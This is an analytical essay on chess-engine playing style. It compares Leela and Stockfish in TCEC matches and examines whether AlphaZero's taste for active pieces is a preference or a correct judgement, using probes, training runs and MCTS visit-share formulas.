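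a\* = argmax PF(τ(b, a), b)

Here b is the agent's belief about its situation, which it may not fully observe, and τ(b, a) is the situation it expects after action a. Lin assumes only that the agent's preferences are consistent for any given b. These preferences need not form a single ranking of all situations, since a player may prefer a quiet position when ahead and a wild one when behind. Two agents' styles can therefore be compared only by what they do in the same situation.

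This is difficult in a video game because two agents almost never see exactly the same screen. If a car is one pixel further to the left, the image is different, even though the player should make the same decision. Lin trains a network to assign every screen to one of a limited number of symbols, called discrete states. The network has to keep enough information to roughly reconstruct the image and to predict the player's action, so screens that differ only in irrelevant details should tend to receive the same symbol.

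Suppose that in one discrete state, a bend in the road with a rival close behind, one agent brakes 70% of the time and another 40%, and that both otherwise accelerate. Turning one set of probabilities into the other means moving 0.3 from braking to accelerating, so the distance is 0.3. In a second state, both brake half the time and the distance is 0. The average over these two shared states is 0.15. This distance needs no human list of stylish or aggressive actions, so the objection to Pohl's score does not apply. Lin reports that an earlier attempt to tell styles apart by comparing overall collections of screens, without matching situations, did no better than chance.

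The symbols must be coarse enough for two agents to have many states in common. But if they are too coarse, the method treats different situations as the same, and a difference in circumstances looks like a difference in style. Lin used a standard set of small photographs to test how much information survives the compression. A network that had to represent each picture as one of 65,536 symbols classified 91.0% correctly, compared with 94.9% for a network without the restriction. The loss is small, but most games require much more complex decisions than classifying a photograph.

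Chess positions are discrete, so a tester can give two programs exactly the same position, as Dailey did. This isn't possible with game records alone, because players seldom reach identical positions after the opening. Another approach is to test whether players can be identified from their moves. *The Essence of a Player*, an article on the chess site Lichess, describes a model of this kind by the AI research engineer Jason Carlson. He first trained a base model on two million moves to predict what a typical player of a given rating would do. It combines Maia, a family of networks that imitate human players, with evaluations from Stockfish. He then froze the base model and trained a list of 32 numbers for each of 2,026 players to account for the moves the base model had failed to predict. These numbers are meant to represent the player's style.

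This design accounts for strength by defining style as a departure from what is normal at the player's level. Rating explained only 6% of the variance in the style numbers. Identifying players from these numbers succeeded 7 to 34 times as often as chance, and 100 moves gave much the same result as 1,000. With 2,026 candidates, however, chance is about 0.05%, so even 34 times chance is only 1.7%. Carlson's labels for famous players were less convincing than the numbers. He had classed Garry Kasparov as an attacker, but Kasparov's nearest neighbour in the model was Vladimir Kramnik, whom most people would describe quite differently.

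Carlson studied humans, and Lin's experiments cover video games, the puzzle 2048 and Go. Researchers could apply both methods to Leela and Stockfish. Carlson's idea of subtracting the typical move for a given strength would suit them particularly well.

### Leela and Stockfish in matches

Leela and Stockfish have met many times in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the best-known tournament for chess programs. The two finalists usually play 100 games. The organisers choose the openings, and each program plays every opening once with White and once with Black. According to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, Stockfish beat Leela in the final of September 2025 with 36 wins, 21 losses and 43 draws. This is a score of 57.5%, or a lead of about 53 Elo points. According to *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025), one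 of the 36 wins was game 43, which Leela lost on time in a drawn position, probably because of a programming error.

Leela last won a final in 2020, by 52.5 to 47.5. Stockfish has won each of their finals since then, sometimes narrowly, as in 2023, when both finals ended 52 to 48. In 2026 Leela did not reach the final, and Stockfish beat a newcomer, Reckless, by 59 to 41. Uski (2026), in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, noted that Leela had scored 50% against Stockfish in the preceding division, but another forum member pointed out that they had played few games there.

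The two programs are thus close enough in strength for a comparison of style to make sense. But Stockfish's lead of about 50 points means that it plays better moves in some positions, so some differences between them reflect strength rather than style. Leela also runs on graphics processors and Stockfish on ordinary ones, and the organisers can't make the two exactly equal. The contempt setting could also distort the comparison, but the developers set it to 0 for the 2023 and 2024 finals, according to Leela Chess Zero's records.

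The programs play each opening twice, swapping colours, so a match also allows a small comparison of their styles. The last pair of games in 2025 began from a King's Indian Defence with a blocked centre. As White, Leela pushed a pawn on the edge of the board to the seventh rank, where the black king sheltered behind it, and the game was drawn. When Stockfish played White, it left that pawn on the fourth rank and exchanged pieces. It let Leela build up an attack on the other side of the board, which failed, and Stockfish won a slow ending. Leela was the more aggressive program in these games, but the comparison is imperfect because each program faced a different opponent.

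### What experts see in the games

In 2020, observers contrasted Leela's judgement with Stockfish's calculation. In its *TCEC S17 SUper FInal report* (2020), the Leela Chess Zero team called Stockfish a fast and impressive tactician whose positional play was sometimes dubious, and admitted that Leela made tactical blunders and sometimes let winning positions end in perpetual check. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster who had studied AlphaZero, judged in *The TCEC17 Computer Chess Superfinal*, about the same match, that Leela had more ways to cause Stockfish problems when playing White, particularly in structures like the King's Indian, the Benoni and the French Defence.

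That contrast lasted less than a year. *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal*, Sadler's regular report on the next season, described Leela as solid but without a cutting edge, and Stockfish as formidable when it had the initiative.

 

Two seasons later, in one of the openings described in *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal*, Leela was the more aggressive side with White, and Stockfish held with a static defence. The programs and the openings had changed by then, but commentators may also have generalised from a few striking games.

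By 2025 Stockfish was making the kind of long-term sacrifice once associated with AlphaZero and Leela. In *Whole-board play!*, Sadler (2025) analysed a game from that year's final in which Stockfish let Leela take a rook for a bishop on move 15. Stockfish evaluated its own advantage at 1.54 pawns, which fell to 0.67 by move 19 and rose to 2.23 by move 24, as it broke through in the centre. Stockfish had no quick way to win the material back, so the sacrifice was not the sort of combination Whittington wanted to exclude.

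The game reminded Sadler of one from 2020 in which Stockfish had also given up a rook for a bishop on one side of the board and then attacked on the other. Stockfish still used its handwritten formula at that time. Two games are weak evidence of a lasting style, but the earlier one shows that Stockfish could play this way without a neural network or Leela's data.

Another game from the same final looks like a straightforward attack, with Stockfish, playing White, advancing its pawns against Leela's king. In *The smallest details*, Sadler (2025) investigated why Stockfish had rated its position so highly, at about 1.8 pawns, before the attack began. He found that the advantage depended on the queens still being on the board and on a weak black pawn on the far side. When he moved a neighbouring black pawn back to protect the weak one, White's advantage became slight. When he removed the queens,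 the programs drew every game. The attack was good only because of a pawn far away from it, so the reward may have favoured attacking here as a means of winning, even though a spectator would see a preference for pawn storms.

The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) describes a game from April 2025 in which Leela drew from a position that Stockfish had evaluated as a practically certain win for itself. Leela gave up its queen and built a fortress, a defensive set-up that the opponent can't break into even with much more material, and the game ended in a draw after 132 moves. Stockfish's evaluation was wrong, so this was also a difference in skill rather than taste, and it should disappear as Stockfish improves. The announcement of Stockfish 18, the next major release, lists significantly better evaluation of fortresses among the improvements.

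### Search, speed and training data

The programs differ in how they search, how large their networks are, and what those networks learned from. Each difference could affect how they play.

Leela's search values a move by averaging the results of its simulations. If 95 of 100 simulations value a move at 0.30 and the other 5 run into a refutation worth -1, the average is 0.235, so the move still looks good. Alpha-beta search would value the move at -1 as soon as it found the refutation, because it values a move by the opponent's best reply. Leela's average eventually falls as more simulations follow the refutation, but the search may take a long time to try a reply with a low prior. According to Leela Chess Zero's documentation, the program misses relatively shallow tactics for its level. Averaging might also steer Leela towards positions in which most continuations are good, and away from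 those in which a single difficult line wins. That would be an effect on style, but nobody has isolated it in the matches.

Leela's developers also adjust the search by hand. In the finals of 2023 and 2024 they set the policy temperature to about 1.4, which flattens the priors. A six-to-one ratio between the priors of two moves, for example, becomes about 3.6 to one. How Leela divides its search between two equally good moves therefore depends partly on a number the developers chose.

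A larger network slows the search. Stockfish's network is small enough for it to search over 500 million positions per second on the most powerful hardware. Leela's is much larger and slower, so Leela searches far fewer positions and has to evaluate each one well. Sadmine, Husna and Müller compared the two in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero*, using endings with up to five pieces, for which computers have worked out the correct result of every move. With almost no search, Stockfish 15.1 chose a move that gave up the win in 1.47% of winning positions and a losing move in 1.67% of drawn positions. Leela's figures were 1.32% and 1.07%. Searching only 400 positions reduced both programs' errors and narrowed the gap between them.

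These results suggest that Leela's network is better at recognising draws, which fits the fortress game. But Sadmine and colleagues limited Stockfish's rating to 2850, so some of its errors may come from the handicap. The study also counts only mistakes that change the result, so it provides little evidence about which moves the programs prefer when several are equally good.

Shared training data complicates the comparison most. On June 14, 2021, Leela's team announced in *The importance of open data* that Stockfish had begun using a network trained on Leela's data. Hartmann confirms that Stockfish's networks were still being trained on such data in September 2025. He adds that other leading programs use it too, including Obsidian, which relies on Leela's data, and Torch, which uses an equal mixture of Leela's data and its own. Leela and Stockfish have therefore not been independent since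 2021. If they agree about a position, Stockfish may have learned the judgement from Leela, so their agreement is no longer evidence that two different methods have reached the same truth.

Even so, Stockfish may not have picked up Leela's style. Stockfish's network learns to match evaluations of positions, but Leela's preference between equally good moves can come from its move priors, which Stockfish's network does not have. If Leela gives two positions the same value but usually heads for the first, the evaluations don't show that habit. Stockfish could therefore learn Leela's judgement of which side is better, including its errors, and still choose differently between moves that Leela values equally.

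Some existing results suggest how much each of these causes matters. Fat Fritz and Leela share a search program but not a network, and they disagreed on 44% of positions in FireFather's test, so the network alone makes a considerable difference. Stockfish 12 kept the alpha-beta search of earlier versions but added a neural network. In the same test, Stockfish 11 was closest to version 10, and Stockfish 12 was closest to version 13, as one would expect if the new evaluation had changed the program's choices. Hartmann's first impression of PlentyChess, which uses alpha-beta search but learned from its own data, was that its evaluations were very different from Stockfish's. But he thinks Stockfish's search is still what separates it from its competitors, since so many of them use similar data and tools.

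The evidence shows that programs with the same goal can play in different styles. Leela and Stockfish are both built to win chess games, and both have gone through years of selection by game results, yet at nearly equal strength they still prefer different moves in a large share of positions. The evidence doesn't show which cause is responsible, and it can't show what reinforcement learning does by itself because Stockfish is not a pure reinforcement learner. Separating the causes would require changing one component at a time. For instance, researchers could run Leela's network inside an alpha-beta search and Stockfish's evaluation inside a Monte Carlo search, then compare all four combinations on positions where the best moves are nearly tied.

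## Does AlphaZero prefer active pieces, or judge them correctly?

AlphaZero is known for giving up material to make its own pieces more active or its opponent's pieces useless. Its reward does not refer to activity, so this habit could be a preference for active pieces. It could also reflect a correct judgement that active pieces help to win games, in which case the reward favours the habit as a means to winning.

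### Giving up material for activity

Sadler and Regan (2019) describe the habit in detail in *Game Changer*, a book based on games and evaluations that DeepMind gave them. They devote two chapters to the mobility of AlphaZero's pieces and another to its sacrifices. In their account, AlphaZero keeps its own pieces mobile and restricts its opponent's, especially the king.

One of their examples, from 2017, can be followed using only the textbook values of the pieces: 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. AlphaZero, playing White against Stockfish 8, was two pawns behind. Stockfish moved its queen into the corner, next to its king, a retreat that Sadler's engines also chose after six hours or more of analysis. AlphaZero then gave up a rook for a knight, leaving it the equivalent of four pawns behind, and moved its other rook close to the black king. Stockfish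 was well ahead by the textbook values, but its queen could now reach only two squares, and White would have captured it on either. Stockfish eventually gave up the queen for a rook and resigned four moves later.

In another game AlphaZero gave away a far-advanced pawn that Sadler had considered one of its strongest assets. While Stockfish's knight went to capture it, AlphaZero pushed its pawns on the other side of the board and shut in the white king. In both games, AlphaZero's main gain from giving up material was that its opponent's pieces became passive.

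Sadler and Regan chose these games to teach from, and a sacrifice that works teaches more than one that ends in a draw. The comparison also depends heavily on Stockfish 8, which still used a handwritten formula to evaluate positions. Matthew Lai, an engineer on AlphaZero, told them that such programs reward mobility with little or no regard for where it matters, so they have to give it a low weight. A neural network may be able to learn where mobility matters and give it a high weight only there. If Lai is right, AlphaZero may just be better than Stockfish at judging when activity is worth a pawn, without having a stronger preference for activity.

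In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) worked with a grandmaster to analyse a line of play from AlphaZero's search that supports Lai's view. White first uses a bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn one square. Some moves later, White gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop and continues to bring out its pieces. White stands better because the pawn's new position leaves Black's king vulnerable, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on its old square. A program that valued activity regardless of the position would have no reason to provoke the pawn move first.

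### Reading concepts out of the network

McGrath and colleagues looked for such judgements inside AlphaZero's network. The network passes each position through 20 layers, and each layer produces 16,384 numbers, called activations. To find out whether the activations contain a human concept such as mobility, they used linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

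g(z) = w·z + b

Here z is the list of activations at one layer, w the list of weights and b the constant. McGrath and colleagues took the correct answers from the mobility score and other scores in Stockfish 8's formula, and from more than a hundred concepts they programmed themselves. They fitted the weights on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested the probe on 30,000 others. They also penalized large weights, which pushed most of the weights to zero, so that the probe would detect a concept the network had already computed rather than compute it from other information.

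For a graded concept such as mobility, the test score is r², which is 1 if the probe's predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always predicting the average. McGrath and colleagues also ran probes on the bare board and on the untrained network, and ran probes that had to predict random numbers instead of a concept. These controls matter because a probe can score well on something that is already obvious from the board.

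In a million-step training run, many concepts were hard to read from AlphaZero's network until about step 32,000, then quickly became easier. From about step 64,000, a probe on the tenth layer could predict Stockfish 8's total evaluation with an r² above 0.75, although AlphaZero had never been given Stockfish's formula.

### How much the concepts count

A probe can show that the network contains information about mobility, but not whether mobility raises or lowers its value estimate. For that, McGrath and colleagues fitted a second formula, which predicts AlphaZero's value estimate v from the concepts themselves:

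v = tanh(w·c + b)

This time c is a list of concept scores for a position. The function tanh maps any number to a value between -1 and 1, the same range as the value estimate. McGrath and colleagues refitted the weights for each saved version of the network to track how each concept's weight changed during training.

The first estimate used only the difference between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. If the fitted weights were 0.2 for a pawn and 1.0 for a rook, the estimate would be tanh(0.2), or about 0.20, with one extra pawn and tanh(1.0), or about 0.76, with one extra rook. A rook would be worth five pawns because its weight is five times as large. The real weights settled close to the textbook values after about 128,000 training steps.

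This is evidence against the suggestion by Silver and colleagues at DeepMind that AlphaZero seemed to place less value on material. On average, AlphaZero values a rook relative to a knight much as a textbook does. But textbook values only measure pieces relative to each other. If all the weights in the example were halved, a rook would still be worth five pawns, but an extra rook would raise the estimate only to 0.46. AlphaZero's piece values, measured in pawns, could therefore match the textbook's even if it gave material as a whole less weight relative to activity.

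McGrath and colleagues also compared material directly with other concepts in a regression. They used Stockfish 8's scores for material, mobility, king safety, threats, space and imbalance (which covers combinations of pieces, such as a pair of bishops). They divided each score by its standard deviation, so each weight shows the effect of a typical difference in that score. Material began to have a noticeable weight at about 16,000 training steps, followed by mobility, threats and king safety from about 32,000. Space gained a small weight late in training, and imbalance had almost none.

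Mobility thus helps to predict AlphaZero's value estimate even when the formula also includes material. Since training fits the value estimate to the results of games, this is good evidence that AlphaZero treats activity as a means to winning. It is weaker evidence of how much weight AlphaZero gives activity in any one position. The formula gives mobility a single weight for all positions, whereas Lai argued that a network can vary the weight. The positions also came from human games, where positions like the one with the trapped queen are presumably rare.

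Schut and colleagues studied particular positions rather than averages of this kind, which may explain why they concluded that AlphaZero gives material less importance than humans do, and space and activity more. In one of their positions, AlphaZero is a pawn down but does not hurry to win it back. It advances its kingside pawns while Black's pieces are passive. The grandmaster who had chosen the same first move remarked that Black had no counterplay and White had plenty of time. AlphaZero can value a pawn normally in most positions and still put off winning one back in a position like this.

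McGrath and colleagues repeated the probes on a second training run with a different seed, and the concepts developed in much the same way, although separate runs can settle on different openings. This suggests that chess itself, more than chance, determines which concepts a strong network represents. It is weaker evidence about how much each concept counts in the network's evaluation, because two networks could represent mobility equally clearly and weight it differently.

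### Kramnik's assessment

Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and one of McGrath's co-authors, compared successive versions of AlphaZero using a random sample of 100 games from each pairing. He gave his opinion before he saw the other results, so the regression could not have influenced him.

Kramnik thought the version saved at 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely and lost pieces in complicated exchanges. By 32,000 steps, AlphaZero evaluated material well. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, he thought it improved mainly in king safety. The 32,000-step version had underestimated its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices and overestimated its own attacks. This roughly matches the order in the regression, with material before king safety.

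Kramnik's comparison of AlphaZero at 64,000 and 128,000 training steps is the most useful for the question of taste. The earlier version sometimes gave up material for an attack, and the later one accepted it, defended well, kept the extra material and won. The earlier version had overvalued these attacks, and further training made AlphaZero better at telling which attacks would succeed. If it were attached to attacking for its own sake, we wouldn't expect its play to respond to results in this way.

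Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. To check this, McGrath and colleagues had the versions play 1,000 games from sharp openings and 1,000 from quiet ones. The version at 64,000 steps beat the one at 32,000 by 365 Elo points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones, and the next version gained a further 152 and 123 points. The gains were larger in the sharp openings, as Kramnik expected, but the differences are small, and McGrath and colleagues call them circumstantial evidence.

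### Piece values under other rules

Changing the rules of chess can serve the same purpose as moving the mud on the grid. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet, Hassabis and Kramnik trained AlphaZero from scratch on several variants of chess and estimated the values of the pieces in each. Some variants gave pawns extra moves, such as stepping sideways or advancing two squares from anywhere on the board. In these variants, the other pieces were worth fewer pawns than in ordinary chess.

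The values therefore followed from what wins under each variant's rules. They also partly followed mobility, since a pawn that can move to more squares is a better pawn. But because these are values of pieces rather than of activity, a direct test would fit the weight of mobility in each variant and check whether it rises where mobile pieces win more games.

### The argument for a preference beyond reward

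The argument that AlphaZero values activity for itself has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AlphaZero's reward never mentions activity.
2. AlphaZero gives up material for activity where other strong programs did not.
3. The value it puts on activity is therefore its own, and not the reward's.

The first premise is true of active pieces and equally true of queens, but few people would say that AlphaZero keeps its queen because it likes queens. Schut and colleagues distinguish the one terminal goal of AlphaZero's plans, the result of the game, from the many instrumental goals, such as control of the board.

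The second premise held for Stockfish 8 in 2017 and for the engines on which Sadler checked the games, but by 2020 Stockfish was making similar sacrifices, even with its handwritten formula. If other programs start making the same sacrifices as they get stronger, the most likely reason is that the sacrifices are good.

AlphaZero's results also suggest that it judges active pieces roughly correctly, since a program that greatly overvalued activity could hardly have beaten Stockfish 8 so heavily. But a slight bias that lowered its score by half a percentage point would have gone unnoticed, because chance alone could easily shift the score of a 1,000-game match by that much.

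Defenders of the argument can reply that the correct value of activity in chess depends on who is playing. AlphaZero's value estimate predicts the results of its own games. Suppose a pawn sacrifice leads to a position that a strong attacking program wins 30% of the time and loses 20%, for an expected reward of 0.10. A program that attacks less well wins 18% and loses 25% from the same position, for an expected reward of -0.07. If declining the sacrifice leads to a draw, worth 0, for both programs, the first should sacrifice and the second should not. Each program's estimate is correct for its own play, much as SARSA's estimates near the cliff are correct for an agent that sometimes slips.

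This is a good reply to the claim that AlphaZero simply discovered the truth about active pieces, but it doesn't establish a preference beyond what reward determines. In the example, reward determines each program's choice, since each gets more reward from its own move.

The reply does suggest how chance could shape a program's style. A program that happens to sacrifice often in early training gets more practice with active positions, may become better at playing them, and then has better reason to seek them out. Another run might do the same with quiet positions. The two programs could end up equally strong and value activity differently, each accurately for its own skills. Every choice would maximise the program's own expected reward, but the reward would not have determined which style it developed. No experiment has shown this for activity, and Kramnik's comparison shows that training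 corrects at least the larger errors.

### When the policy and the value estimate disagree

The question in the title assumes that a program has one attitude to each move. But AlphaZero's prior and its value estimate could differ.

Sadler and Regan print a snapshot of AlphaZero's search in which the network's prior and the search's valuation favoured different moves. In a game where AlphaZero had already sacrificed two pawns, its network gave a bishop retreat a prior of 30% and a pawn advance in the centre 10%. After only 64 positions, the search valued the retreat at an expected score of 60% and the advance at 87%. The prior affects which moves are searched first, but usually not the final choice when the difference in value is this large.

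Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found a systematic disagreement of this kind in one of Leela's networks. They gave the network puzzles with a single clearly winning move, let it choose without search, and worked out which move it would have chosen after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle or late layer had found the winning move, but the network finally chose a different one. Of these puzzles, 87% required a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. Yet in 97% of them, the network's value estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move it chose.

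Leela's preference differs from its judgement in some puzzles, where its policy leans towards safe moves even though its value estimate favours a sacrifice. This leaning reduces reward, so it is an error rather than a choice that reward leaves open. The training objective doesn't explain it either. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in training on these puzzles, an average of 93% of its visits went to the winning move, and the policy would have learned to match that. Such positions probably never came up in training. The policy learned to favour safe moves because they are usually right, and it still favours them in the rare positions where they are wrong.

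To test whether caution caused these errors, Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations at a late layer so that the network would put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. The network then solved 72% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. Caution therefore helps in some positions, even among puzzles, where it is usually a disadvantage. With enough search, the complete program finds the moves that the policy alone misses.

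Leela is biased towards safety, the opposite of what AlphaZero's reputation would suggest for a program of the same design. This shows that the moves a program plays after a long search can hide a bias in its policy, so a study of AlphaZero's preferences would have to examine its policy's priors separately. AlphaZero's policy may not have been as cautious as Leela's.

### What would decide the matter

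The most direct test would be to give AlphaZero a choice between two moves with equal prospects, one that keeps more material and one that leads to more active pieces. A researcher could collect many such near ties and count how often AlphaZero chooses the more active pieces. If it chose them much more often than other programs of its strength do, this would be a stylistic disposition. An even split would suggest that it gives up material for activity only as a means to winning.

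The two moves would also need equal chances of winning, not just equal values. An active position often gives both sides more winning chances, so a program that kept choosing it might prefer decisive games to draws, rather than activity itself. AlphaZero's single value isn't enough to distinguish these preferences, but Leela's separate estimates of the chances of a win, draw and loss are, so Leela is the better program to test.

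*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) searches for new concepts by comparing lines of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it rejected. The paper explains that AlphaZero may choose a line because the line increases something, such as piece activity, because it avoids something, or arbitrarily, when the two lines are about equal. To find meaningful concepts, the researchers left out pairs with similar values and visit counts. That was sensible for their purpose, but those are the pairs in which a preference beyond reward would appear.

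Endings with few pieces have known results, so a researcher could use them to check whether AlphaZero's value estimates are too high for the side with the more active pieces. Since fallible players can still win endings that are drawn with perfect play, the researcher should also compare the estimates with the average result of AlphaZero's own games from the same endings. If the side with the more active pieces scored worse than predicted, AlphaZero would be overrating activity.

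Comparing several training runs could then show how much of the weight given to mobility is due to chess and how much to chance. If runs with different seeds give mobility the same weight, the game and the training method probably determine it. If equally strong programs give it different weights, each run has acquired a disposition of its own. McGrath and colleagues had the formula and more than one run, but they compared the probes and the openings across seeds, not the weight of mobility.

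The evidence so far suggests that AlphaZero judges active pieces correctly rather than merely preferring them. Its value estimate reflects mobility, how readily it sacrificed material changed as stronger versions refuted the sacrifices, and the sacrifices depend on details of the position. AlphaZero could also have a preference for active pieces beyond what their value justifies, but it would have to be fairly small or affect only choices between moves of nearly equal value.

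### Dennett's early queen

The philosopher Daniel Dennett discussed a similar case in 1978, in "A Cure for the Common Code". A programmer had told him that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet the program contained no such rule, and the tendency came from how its other rules and calculations worked together.

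Dennett's example shows that a preference can be tacit. An observer can use it to predict what a program will do, even though no part of the program explicitly represents it. AlphaZero's activity could be a preference in this sense even if nobody found it in the network. But the remark about the queen alone isn't enough to tell a taste from a bad judgement, because the rival program may have brought out its queen after overestimating how much good the queen would do.

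A programmer could have read the rival's code, but nobody can read AlphaZero's parameters in the same way. Probes are a partial substitute, showing which information a network makes available, at which layer and from what point in training, none of which is visible in its games. But a probe that predicts mobility may be relying on something that correlates with it, such as how many pieces have left their starting squares. Even if the network does represent mobility, it may not use it to choose moves. McGrath and colleagues say that such methods show correlation, not causation.

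Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, dealt with this problem by adding tests of behaviour. They studied an AlphaZero program for Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. They probed the network for standard patterns, such as two pieces that the opponent cannot keep apart, and then built boards on which the program would win only if it used a given pattern correctly. By the end of training, the program used all the patterns that help a player connect, but they did not test whether an error in representing a pattern leads to an error in play.

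Changing a network's activations comes closer to showing that it uses the information in them. Schut and colleagues shifted AlphaZero's activations towards a concept and found that it solved more puzzles involving that concept, with larger gains for the concepts they had identified more accurately. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) describes activation patching, which replaces some activations with those from a different position and measures how the output changes. In Leela's network, replacing the activations on the squares of certain future moves had an unusually large effect, so the network uses information about later moves.

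The same methods could show whether AlphaZero uses mobility. If reducing its representation of mobility lowered its value estimate for an active position, AlphaZero would be using mobility to predict who will win, which is compatible with pure judgement. If the reduction changed which of two moves AlphaZero picks without changing its value estimate for either, that would be evidence of a taste for active pieces.

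## Stable preferences that differ from one training run to the next

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times to compare how separate runs open a game. They kept the rules, reward and settings the same and changed only the seed, which fixes the network's random starting parameters, the noise in the search and the random draws that select moves early in each practice game. Chess concepts developed in much the same way in the two runs they checked. The runs still came to favor different moves in one of the oldest openings in chess.

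### Four runs and the Ruy Lopez

In the Ruy Lopez, both sides advance the pawn in front of the king two squares, White's knight attacks Black's pawn, Black's knight defends it, and White's bishop then attacks that knight (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5). Black has two main replies. The move 3...a6 attacks the bishop with a pawn, while 3...Nf6, the Berlin Defence, brings out the other knight and attacks a white pawn. After a million training steps, the four networks had these priors:

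| Training run | 3...Nf6 | 3...a6 | 3...Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% |

In every run, 3...Nf6 and 3...a6 together get between 93.5% and 94.8% of the probability, and 3...Bc5 gets about 1%. The runs therefore favor the same two replies and differ only in how they divide the probability between them. One would expect this pattern if game results had determined which moves are good enough and left the choice between them to chance.

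It isn't certain how close the two moves are in strength. McGrath and colleagues see no major theoretical difference between them. Kramnik, their co-author, had championed the Berlin at the top level after a long period in which players thought it slightly worse for Black, so expert opinion has already changed once. The value that each run estimates for each move after a long search would be better evidence, but the priors don't include it. DeepMind had found earlier that independent runs reach similar strength, so neither reply can be much weaker than the other, but a difference of a few Elo points could easily have gone unnoticed.

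The Berlin often leads to an early exchange of queens and a long ending, so a run that favours it will play many more such games. Somebody who watched only Ruy Lopez games might conclude that runs 2 and 3 favour endings in general, when they only favour the Berlin on move three.

The runs kept more options open on White's first move. The spread of a network's move probabilities can be measured as entropy, -Σ p log₂ p, in bits. An even spread over the 20 legal first moves has an entropy of log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. After training, three of the runs had entropies of 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits, about the same as an even choice among seven or eight moves. Runs with similar entropies may still favour different moves, and part of the spread comes from noise in training, which keeps a little probability on every move. Human players' first moves, by contrast, became more varied over time. Nearly all recorded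 games from before 1800 begin with 1.e4, and the entropy of their first moves is 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, the figure for top-level play was 1.87 bits.

### How training can preserve a chance lean

Nothing in AlphaZero's reward favours 3...a6 in one run and 3...Nf6 in another, but the search can keep such a lean going once it exists. If two moves have the same average value Q, only the exploration bonus decides between them. The bonus is C · P · √N / (1 + n), where P is a move's prior, n its visits and N the visits to the position. Each visit to a move lowers its bonus, so the two bonuses stay about equal:

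P₁ / (1 + n₁) = P₂ / (1 + n₂), and so (1 + n₁) / (1 + n₂) = P₁ / P₂

With priors of 0.6 and 0.4, the 800 simulations of a training search divide into about 480 and 320 visits. The policy's training target is each move's share of the visits, which matches the priors, so training toward it leaves them unchanged. If chance had made the priors 0.7 and 0.3, the target would have matched those instead.

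Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, proved a more general result, which also covers moves of unequal value. As the search goes on, each move's share of the visits approaches

λ · P / (α - Q)

Here λ is C√N divided by the sum of N and the number of legal moves, and α is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) explains these shares as the ones that give every move the same total search score. When all the Q values are equal, the denominator is the same for every move, so the shares equal the priors. When one move has a higher Q, its denominator is smaller, so its share is larger than its prior.

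The formula also shows that a small difference in value can reverse a lean. Suppose the two moves have priors of 0.6 and 0.4, C is 1, and the second move is better by 0.01, which is half a percentage point of expected score. After 800 simulations, the shares are 53% and 47%. If the network learned these shares exactly and searched again, the new shares would be 46% and 54%, and after another round they would be 39% and 61%. A longer search corrects the lean in fewer rounds because λ shrinks as N grows. With 80,000 simulations, the first search would give 18% and 82%.

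A preference that arises by chance can survive only if the estimated values of the options are very nearly equal or favour the preferred one. AlphaZero lost one such preference early in training. After 1.e4 e5, the network's probability for 2.d4 rose quickly along with that for 2.Nf3, then fell almost as quickly once 2.Nf3 started to become the standard move.

### From a lean to a strong preference

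All four runs ended with more than 85% on one reply to the Ruy Lopez. Something must have pushed them towards the extremes, because repetition alone would keep a 60–40 split at 60–40.

The noise in training has the opposite effect. It makes up a quarter of the priors at the start of each search, split equally on average among Black's 30 legal moves in this position. In run 1, this lowers the prior of 3...a6 from 89.2% to 67.7%, but that of 3...Nf6 only from 5.5% to 5.0%, so the ratio between them falls from about 16 to one to below 14 to one. If the two moves were exactly tied, the search would give the network this lower ratio as its new target, and the preference would weaken with each round.

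By Grill and colleagues' formula, with C again at 1, the noise and the lean would roughly balance if run 1 valued 3...a6 about 0.005 above 3...Nf6. That difference is a quarter of a percentage point of expected score, far too small for a spectator to notice. Given the table, the runs most likely differ slightly in their value estimates as well as in their priors, even if the two moves are equally good.

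Such differences could arise by accident, because value estimates fluctuate during training. Near an even split, a temporary advantage of 0.01 changes the ratio of the priors by about a third in one fully learned round. Ten more such fluctuations in one direction than in the other would turn an even split into 16 to one.

These preferences could also come from practice, much as a program that sacrifices often in early training might become good at attacking. An agent that usually plays 3...a6 may get better at the positions that follow, which raises its value estimate for the move and leads it to play the move even more often. But AlphaZero also plays White in these games, so it gets the same practice playing against the move. Practice raises the value of 3...a6 only if Black gains more from it than White does, which is plausible but by no means certain in an opening where Black has to defend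 accurately.

Another kind of feedback occurs regardless of which side learns more. If an early network overrates 3...Nf6, the search plays the move often, and the results lower the estimate. But if the network underrates the move, the search seldom plays it, so few results correct the mistake. Underestimates should therefore last longer than overestimates and keep the agent from trying the moves it neglects.

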